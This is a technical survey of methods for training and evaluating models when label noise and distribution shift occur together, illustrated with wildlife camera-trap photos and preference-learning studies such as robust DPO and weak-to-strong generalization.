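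Fixed benchmarks make label noise look milder because their answers don't come from a policy optimized to exploit the reward model's mistakes. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench fell only from 84.3% to 75.7% when half the training labels were arbitrary. RewardBench's prompts and answers differ from the training data, so this result tests the effect of noise under some distribution shift.

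*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) addresses both problems in one DPO objective. It allows for changes in the mix of user groups, in the prompts within each group, and in the preferences themselves, including flips. None of the earlier methods in the paper's comparison has a separate component for more than one of these changes. TPO gives extra weight to groups with high losses, slightly alters each prompt's numerical representation in the most harmful direction, and assumes that up to a share ρ of the preferences could be reversed.

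The last part has a simple form, which follows from their definitions if reversing a label has a cost of 1. Because ℓ(−d) = ℓ(d) + d, the worst case for a comparison with a positive difference d is

ℓ(d) + ρd

With ρ = 0.1, this loss is lowest at d = ln 9 ≈ 2.2, so training doesn't push the model to become more confident than that. For positive d, the formula is identical to label smoothing, one of the remedies Wang, Zheng and colleagues used in 2024.

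Jian and Yang report that TPO performed about as well as or better than standard and robust DPO methods under several shifts. But like Group DRO, TPO tends to give more weight to a group with many wrong labels, and setting a larger ρ for that group raises its loss further. Capping how far the group weights can move from their training values limits this effect.

### Learning from a weaker model

People may not be able to judge the work of models that are more capable than they are. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied an analogy in which a weak model labels data and a stronger pretrained model trains on those labels. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

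(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

If a weak model scores 60%, and a strong model scores 75% when trained on the weak model's labels and 90% when trained on correct labels, then training on the weak labels has recovered half of the 30-point gap. In the language tasks, strong models consistently beat the weak models that labeled their training data, probably because the strong models already had the relevant knowledge and training on the weak labels only had to bring it out. The gains were much smaller for reward models.

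When a weak model labels the training data for a strong model, distribution shift changes how noisy the labels are. This is because the weak model's error rate, unlike a human volunteer's, depends on what it was trained on. If the weak model is right on 90% of familiar data and 60% of new data, moving to the new data raises the noise rate from 10% to 40%. The weak model also gets the same kinds of input wrong each time, and the strong model can learn that pattern of mistakes as easily as the real task.

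Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that under such shifts the strong model often did worse than its weak teachers. Their method, RAVEN, uses several weak models and learns how much to trust each one while it trains the strong model. If ŷ_k(x) is the prediction of weak model k, the strong model f trains on a weighted mixture:

minimize the average of ℓ(f(x), Σ_k w_k ŷ_k(x)) over both f and w, with weights w_k ≥ 0 that add up to 1

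With cross-entropy, this loss is the weighted average of the strong model's losses against each teacher. If those losses are 0.4, 0.9 and 1.1, equal weights give 0.8, and moving weight to the first teacher lowers it. RAVEN therefore shifts weight to the teacher whose labels the strong model fits most easily. This works if accurate labels agree best with what the strong model learned in pretraining. Training starts with examples on which the weak teachers agree, so that RAVEN doesn't commit to the wrong one early.

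The paper reports that RAVEN beat alternative methods by more than 30% on out-of-distribution tasks and at least matched them on in-distribution tasks. The tests covered image classification, text classification and preference data. RAVEN also gave higher weights to the more accurate weak models, although it had no correct labels with which to identify them.

No choice of weights can correct a mistake that all the teachers make. If every weak model labels a wildebeest at dusk as a buffalo, every mixture of their labels is also "buffalo", and the photo becomes one of the starting examples because the models agree. DL4ND has the same weakness when volunteers at every camera make the same error.

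### Where the comparison with image classification fails

A photo of a wildebeest or a buffalo has a correct label even if nobody can tell which animal it shows, but two answers to a question may have no correct ranking. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that collecting more data is unlikely to resolve this uncertainty about preferences, because raters differ from one another and the same rater may choose differently on another day.

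The noise transition matrix assumes that each example has a true class, so it doesn't fit cases where raters disagree because their preferences differ. Suppose 600 of 1,000 raters prefer a short answer and 400 prefer a detailed one. If they all reported their preferences accurately, it would be a mistake to call this a 40% noise rate. A method that flips the minority's labels would produce 1,000 votes for the short answer. If 80% of later users prefer detail, the cleaned data would contain no evidence of that preference. With the original votes and a record of who cast them, a developer could have adjusted for the change in users.

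Some comparisons do have a wrong answer, for instance when a rater misses a false statement. These errors rarely look random. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models flips whose probability depends on features of the example, such as length. It finds that DPO loses accuracy quickly as these flips become more common, while methods designed for noisy preferences lose somewhat less. As with the photos taken at dusk, asking more raters doesn't help if most of them make the same mistake.

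## How should a pipeline for both problems be built and tested?

Before training starts, a team has to make decisions that limit what it can do later. For example, without expert labels from the new cameras, it can't find out whether a relabelling step helped there. Experiments with both problems support some of the choices below, while others are based on theory or on tests of one problem at a time.

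### Finding out what the noise and the shift look like

The pattern of the errors matters more than their overall rate. Jo and colleagues assign each group its own noise rate, which a team can estimate by having experts relabel some of the group's training photos. The team should sample each group separately, because 400 photos drawn at random would include only about eight from a group that makes up 2% of the data. If experts find 15 errors in 100 photos from one group, the 95% confidence interval for its noise rate runs from about 9% to 23%, which is precise enough to distinguish it from a group with 60% noise.

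Such an audit narrows the choice of method. A robust loss or a vote among similar photos suits scattered errors, while DL4ND, which compares cameras, suits errors that differ between cameras. If volunteers everywhere make the same mistake, the team needs trusted labels. This advice is based on what each method assumes. The experiments show that methods can fail when an assumption is false, but they don't test whether an audit helps a team choose between them.

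Unlabelled photos from the new cameras show whether reweighting could be enough to handle the shift. Conditions that never occurred in training require labelled examples or augmentation that imitates those conditions.

### Deciding which labels to buy

*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, the paper that introduced GSR, advises teams with a limited budget to spend it on the quality of the reference set. POTER's tests support this advice, since flipping 30% of the reference labels did more damage than discarding 90% of the examples. But neither experiment compares equal spending on reference labels, extra volunteer answers and photos from more cameras, so the best way to divide a budget among them is unknown. Extra volunteer answers are good value where errors are random, but poor value where most volunteers agree on the wrong species.

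The team should use different expert-labelled photos for setting weights and for choosing a model. Adjusting thousands of weights to suit a small set of photos can overfit that set, even if the model never trains on it directly. The GSR paper illustrates this on CelebA and splits its trusted data in half for this reason. The final test needs a third set that was not used in either step.

### Deciding whether to select examples

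The safest starting point is a strong model trained on all the examples. Wang and colleagues compared ERM with five noisy-label methods on VLCS, which has natural label noise:

| Accuracy on VLCS (%) | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.5 | 84.6 |
| ELR | 90.3 | 82.3 |
| UNICON | 89.9 | 84.0 |
| DISC | 88.7 | 82.5 |
| PLM | 87.9 | 82.6 |
| DL4ND | 90.5 | 86.8 |

ELR, UNICON and DISC improved ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, so a team that tested only on ID data would have adopted a method without seeing this drop. Selecting examples by sorting them into clean and suspect isn't the only cause of harm, because ELR and PLM don't do it. Selection also doesn't always hurt, since DL4ND uses it and improved both scores. On the cell images of CHAMMI-CP, however, DISC reduced even ID accuracy, from 77.1% to 43.3%.

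A team can check a selection method with little effort before using it. Experts examine 100 of the examples it flags as suspect and count how many of the recorded labels are right and how many of the proposed replacements are right. Relabelling improves the labels only if the second number is higher. Suppose 74 of the replacements are right, which is about the rate DL4ND achieved on TerraIncognita with 40% noise. Relabelling is then a clear improvement if 40 of the recorded labels were right, but it makes the labels worse if 80 were. The team should also count each group separately, because the labels can improve overall while those for rare species get worse. None of the experiments covered here tests this check.

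### Removing suspects or relabelling them

Relabelling did better than removal in most of the comparisons by Wang and colleagues, but the benefit was mainly on familiar data. The table shows how much higher accuracy was when DL4ND relabelled its suspects than when it discarded them:

| Gain from relabelling (points) | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| VLCS, SAGM+SWAD | +3.4 | +1.4 |
| VLCS, ERM++ | +5.8 | +0.2 |
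| CHAMMI-CP, SAGM+SWAD | +5.7 | +0.1 |
| CHAMMI-CP, ERM++ | +0.4 | −1.1 |

These results give little reason to prefer either option for a model that will work only at new cameras. If the model must also keep working at the old ones, relabelling is the better default. If a species has only a few dozen photos, experts can check all its suspect photos by hand. This avoids both kinds of mistake, although none of these experiments includes such a check.

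### Keeping cameras and groups represented

Selection can remove most of a camera's photos or most of a rare group, so the team should count how many examples remain from each camera and group after every selection step. One remedy is to treat the same share of every domain as suspect. When Wang and colleagues did this with UNICON, average accuracy rose in five of six comparisons.

However, relabelling the same share of every dataset makes little sense when noise rates differ as much as they do in VLCS. The paper's counts put the share of questionable photos at 60% in LabelMe, 43% in SUN09, 14% in VOC2007 and 0.1% in Caltech. Most of these photos show a second class as well as the labelled one, so the recorded label is often incomplete rather than false. Relabelling 20% of Caltech would change about 280 photos to deal with one questionable label.

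Clean labels mattered more than domain balance in another experiment from the same paper, which used the class "person" with Caltech as the test domain. A strict selection kept 20% of the examples, mostly VOC2007 photos, and gave the highest accuracy. A looser selection kept the domains balanced but let in more wrong labels.

A reasonable compromise is to set a minimum number of photos for each combination of species and camera, and let the shares vary above it. This prevents the worst losses without requiring good labels to be treated as unreliable. The suggestion is an inference from the mixed results, and none of these studies compared such minimums with equal shares.

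### Deciding when to stop training

A network that trains for long enough memorizes wrong labels, and under some shifts this lowers OOD accuracy even if ID accuracy does not drop. Long training also weakens the effect of example weights, because once a network fits every example, all the losses are close to zero and weighting them differently changes little.

The GSR paper explains that this is why GSR applies its weights only to held-back examples that the network hasn't fitted. A team that trains a whole network on weighted examples needs early stopping or strong regularization instead. Early stopping is also safer when the main training set is noisy, because GSR's noise test left that set's labels unchanged.

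DL4ND also requires choosing when to stop its warm-up. Wang and colleagues suggest stopping when validation accuracy starts to rise more slowly, a point that can be found in a single run. This rule is rough and could easily miss the best warm-up length on TerraIncognita, where a few hundred steps made the difference between a useful gain and almost none.

### Choosing a model with noisy validation labels

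Early stopping, hyperparameters and the choice of method all depend on validation accuracy, and the validation labels may be wrong too. Take a task with two classes and symmetric noise. A correct prediction agrees with the recorded label if the label is right, which has probability 1 − η. A wrong prediction agrees with it if the label is wrong, which has probability η. A model with true accuracy a therefore has an apparent accuracy of

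a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η = η + (1 − 2η)a

Qiao and Low use the same formula, written for errors, in one of their proofs. At η = 0.2, true accuracies of 90% and 80% appear as 74% and 68%. The better model still ranks first, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, so telling the two models apart with the same reliability takes about 1/0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as many validation photos. With K classes, the gap is multiplied by 1 − ηK/(K − 1), which is 0.78 for ten classes at the same noise rate.

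The ranking is reliable only if the noise rate is below one half and the same for every photo, and the label errors are independent of the model's mistakes. Independence fails if the model has learned the volunteers' labeling habits and the validation labels reflect the same habits.

Now suppose the noise rate is 10% for day photos and 60% for dusk photos. Model A classifies 95% of day photos and 50% of dusk photos correctly. Model B manages 92% and 80%. At dusk, the formula becomes 0.6 − 0.2a, so the better model gets the lower score: 50% for A and 44% for B. If dusk photos make up 5% of the data at the old cameras and 30% at the new ones, the four possible validation sets give these scores (all the numbers are invented):

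| Apparent accuracy (%) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Old cameras, volunteers' labels | 84.2 | 81.6 |
| Old cameras, experts' labels | 92.8 | 91.4 |
| New cameras, volunteers' labels | 75.2 | 71.7 |
| New cameras, experts' labels | 81.5 | 88.4 |

Model B scores almost seven points higher than model A on photos from the new cameras, but three of the four validation sets favour model A. Validating on correctly labelled photos from the old cameras gives too little weight to dusk photos, and validating on new-camera photos with volunteers' labels lowers the score of the model that gets dusk photos right.

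### The validation data that published studies use

Most of the joint studies choose their models with better data than many projects have:

| Study | Data used to choose the model | Labels in that data |
|---|---|---|
| Qiao and Low, domain shifts | 20% of the data from the test domain | No noise added |
| Qiao and Low, Waterbirds and CelebA | The standard validation set, scored by worst group | No noise added |
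| Jo and colleagues | A validation set from the test distribution | Correct, with group labels |
| The GSR paper | Half of the standard validation set | No noise added, with group labels |
| Wang and colleagues | A validation set, recommended for the warm-up length | Not specified |

On PACS, 20% of the test domain is 334 to 786 labelled images from a style the model is not supposed to have seen. Published accuracies may therefore be too optimistic for a team without such labels. Qiao and Low suggest that a good model selection method could matter more than the choice of algorithm.

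Any comparison should give the baseline the same advantages as the method being tested. If the method uses 500 trusted photos to set its weights or hyperparameters, the baseline should be able to use them too, for instance to retrain its last layer.

A team with no labels from the new cameras can leave some old cameras out of training and validate on those. This favors models that cope with a change of camera, and it works to the extent that the new cameras differ from the old ones in the same ways as the old ones differ from each other. An expert still needs to check the labels from the left-out cameras, for the reasons in the example above.

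### The two-by-two test

To measure how the problems interact, a team trains the same method on cleaner and noisier labels, and scores both models on familiar and on shifted data. All the test labels should be correct. The results of Wang and colleagues for SAGM allow this calculation on two datasets:

| SAGM | No added noise (%) | 40% noise (%) | Points lost | Share of accuracy retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
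| Office-Home, ID | 83.4 | 62.0 | 21.4 | 74% |
| Office-Home, OOD | 69.1 | 52.0 | 17.1 | 75% |
| TerraIncognita, ID | 86.7 | 56.4 | 30.3 | 65% |
| TerraIncognita, OOD | 51.3 | 30.9 | 20.4 | 60% |

On Office-Home, noise alone lowers accuracy by 21.4 points and shift alone lowers it by 14.3. If the losses added up, accuracy with both problems would be 83.4 − 21.4 − 14.3 = 47.7%. The actual accuracy is 52.0%, so the combined loss is 4.3 points smaller than the sum.

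With noisy labels, the model kept about three quarters of its correct answers on both the unshifted and the shifted data. It lost fewer percentage points on the shifted data because it had fewer correct answers to lose there, so the smaller drop isn't evidence that shift protects the model from noise. If noise removed the same share of correct answers on both datasets, accuracy with both problems would be 69.1 × 62.0/83.4 = 51.4%, very close to the actual result.

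The number of accuracy points lost to noise is the number of additional photos per hundred that the model will mislabel, so a team can use it to estimate the cost of correcting them. The share of accuracy the model retains despite noise is a better guide to whether shift makes it more vulnerable to noise. The two measures lead to opposite conclusions on TerraIncognita, where noise lowers accuracy by ten fewer points at new locations than at familiar ones, but the model keeps a smaller share of its accuracy at the new locations.

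With few classes, a team should subtract the accuracy of guessing before calculating how much accuracy a method retains under noise. Jo and colleagues found that Group DRO's accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.6% to 52.2% at 30% noise. Guessing would score 50%, so the model kept only 2.2 of its 40.6 points above chance, or about 5%. Without the subtraction, the figure would be 58%.

The test also suggests what to fix. If accuracy is low at new cameras whichever labels the model learned from, better volunteer labels won't help much, and the money should go into photos from more places. If accuracy is low at both old and new cameras when the model learned from noisy labels, the money is better spent on improving the labels.

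### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A deployed classifier will also meet animals that belong to none of its classes. Many systems add a detector that scores how unfamiliar each photo looks and sends the most unfamiliar ones to a person. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, tested how noisy training labels affect these detectors. They trained 396 image classifiers on clean labels or on labels with human or artificial errors, and added to each one 20 detectors that don't require retraining the classifier.

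Even the mildest noise did damage. With about 9% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, the median AUC across all models fell by more than five points. The next table gives the highest AUC that four of the detectors reached with any of the classifiers trained on each set of labels:

| AUC (%), 2024 | CIFAR-10, correct labels | CIFAR-10N, about 9% noise | CIFAR-10N, about 40% noise | Clothing1M, correct labels | Clothing1M, about 38% noise |
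|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP: the probability of the predicted class | 91.3 | 85.2 | 82.5 | 77.6 | 66.0 |
| KNN: distance to the nearest training images | 93.6 | 90.1 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 85.5 |
| MDS: distance to the nearest class in feature space | 96.1 | 87.9 | 86.7 | 87.1 | 91.0 |
| GRAM: correlations between features at several layers | 94.5 | 89.5 | 88.6 | 91.0 | 89.1 |

The main weakness is that most detectors can't distinguish an unfamiliar image from a familiar one that the classifier misclassifies. For MSP, the median AUC on this comparison was about 50% however accurate the classifier was, which is the same as guessing. Only four detectors had a median of at least 60%.

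This explains much of the link between accuracy and detection. The overall AUC is an average over familiar images, so for a classifier with accuracy a it equals

a × AUC on correctly classified images + (1 − a) × AUC on misclassified images

Suppose the two AUCs are 90% and 50%. The overall AUC is then 88% at 95% accuracy and 78% at 70% accuracy. Label noise can therefore lower a detector's overall AUC by ten points without changing its AUC on either kind of image.

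Whether that is a fault depends on what the flags are for. A detector that also catches misclassified wildebeest saves work if experts review every flagged photo anyway, but if the flags are meant to find species new to the reserve, the same detector fills the queue with dark photos of wildebeest.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that distance-based detectors working on features held up best. However, GRAM's performance depended heavily on the type of network, and was often worse than guessing with two of the three types they tried. Early stopping helped almost every detector. Label errors spread evenly over all images usually did more harm than human errors at the same rate, although classification accuracy was similar. The researchers attribute this to evenly spread errors making the network less confident about all images, while concentrated errors let it stay confident about the other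 images.

They also tested whether setting up a detector requires clean labels. MDS and two other detectors did better with the large noisy training set than with a much smaller clean one, but GRAM did slightly better with the clean set. A team can therefore usually save its expert labels for other purposes.

Another test was closer to a wildlife project. Classifiers pretrained on ImageNet learned half of the bird species in CUB, or half of the aircraft models in another collection, and the detectors had to flag images of the other half as unknown. Artificial label noise again lowered the AUC, and all 20 detectors did poorly at separating images of unknown classes from misclassified images of known ones. The study did not include classifiers trained with noisy-label methods, but Mao and colleagues later tested such classifiers.

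### A complete plan for the wildlife cameras

Suppose a project has 60,000 photos from 40 cameras, with several volunteer answers for each, and has just installed 12 cameras in a new reserve. Its experts have time to label 2,500 photos. They could divide the work like this:

| Photos | Source | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | Old cameras, 100 each of day photos, night photos, empty frames and rare species | Estimate the noise rate of each group |
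| 100 | Training photos that a method wants to relabel | Check the relabelling |
| 500 | Old cameras, in weeks left out of training | ID test |
| 500 | Eight of the new cameras | Reference set |
| 400 | The same eight cameras, on other days | Validation |
| 600 | The other four new cameras | OOD test |

The sizes are illustrative, but the sets must be kept separate. Photos from one burst are nearly identical, so they must all stay in the same set. Keeping four cameras for the final test shows how well the model performs at sites that were not used to develop it.

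1. **Prepare two sets of training labels for the same photos.** One pools all the volunteers' answers, and the other uses a single answer chosen at random for each photo. At the error rates of Snapshot Serengeti, they would have about 2% and 15% noise. This gives the two-by-two test real human errors, whereas the added noise in TerraIncognita followed fixed pairs that the researchers picked by hand, such as bobcat recorded as coyote.
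2. **Train a baseline.** Start from a pretrained network, use ERM++ on all the photos, and stop when validation accuracy stops improving.
3. **Add three alternatives, one at a time.** Retrain the baseline's last layer on the reference set, relabel suspects with DL4ND using cameras as domains, and reweight the photos with POTER. DL4ND should leave alone any species that only one camera has recorded.
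4. **Check the relabelling.** Drop DL4ND if its replacements are right less often than the recorded labels, and exclude any group for which that is true.
5. **Tune every candidate equally.** Try 20 settings for each of the four candidates on each set of labels. Tuning only on the pooled labels would make the noisy results worse for the wrong reason. Choose by macro F1 on the validation set, and look at the worst group before accepting the winner.
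6. **Run the two-by-two test.** Train the four candidates on both sets of labels with three random seeds each, which makes 24 final runs. Score every model on the ID and OOD tests, and report points lost, the share retained and the results for each camera.

The team should choose the candidate that did best on the validation set with pooled labels, since those are the labels the project will use. The OOD test then gives an unbiased estimate of that candidate's accuracy. If the team used the OOD test to choose the winner, the estimate would be too high. With 600 photos and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 1.6 points, and the true uncertainty is larger because photos from the same camera resemble one another, so a lead of one or two points over the baseline doesn't justify a more complicated method.

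The team should report worst-group accuracy because nobody knows what mix of photos the next camera will produce. As Jo and colleagues point out, accuracy on any mixture of the same groups can't fall below accuracy on the worst one. If the model gets 95% of day photos and 60% of night photos right, it will get at least 60% right at any site where the photos in each group look like those in the test. But with only 50 night photos, that 60% would have a standard error of seven points. If a random sample contains too few night photos, the team should add more to the test and weight them back down when it calculates the average.

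Before deployment, the team adds a distance-based detector. To test it, they train a copy of the classifier without two of the known species and check whether the detector flags photos of those two. They score separately how well it distinguishes these photos from correctly classified photos of the other species and from misclassified ones.

After deployment, experts review the flagged photos plus 50 random ones from each new camera every month. The random sample is needed because a detector can miss the classifier's confident mistakes, such as wildebeest at dusk that it has learned to label as buffalo. If the error rate in the random sample rises well above the rate in the OOD test, the project labels a new reference set from the cameras where the errors occur.
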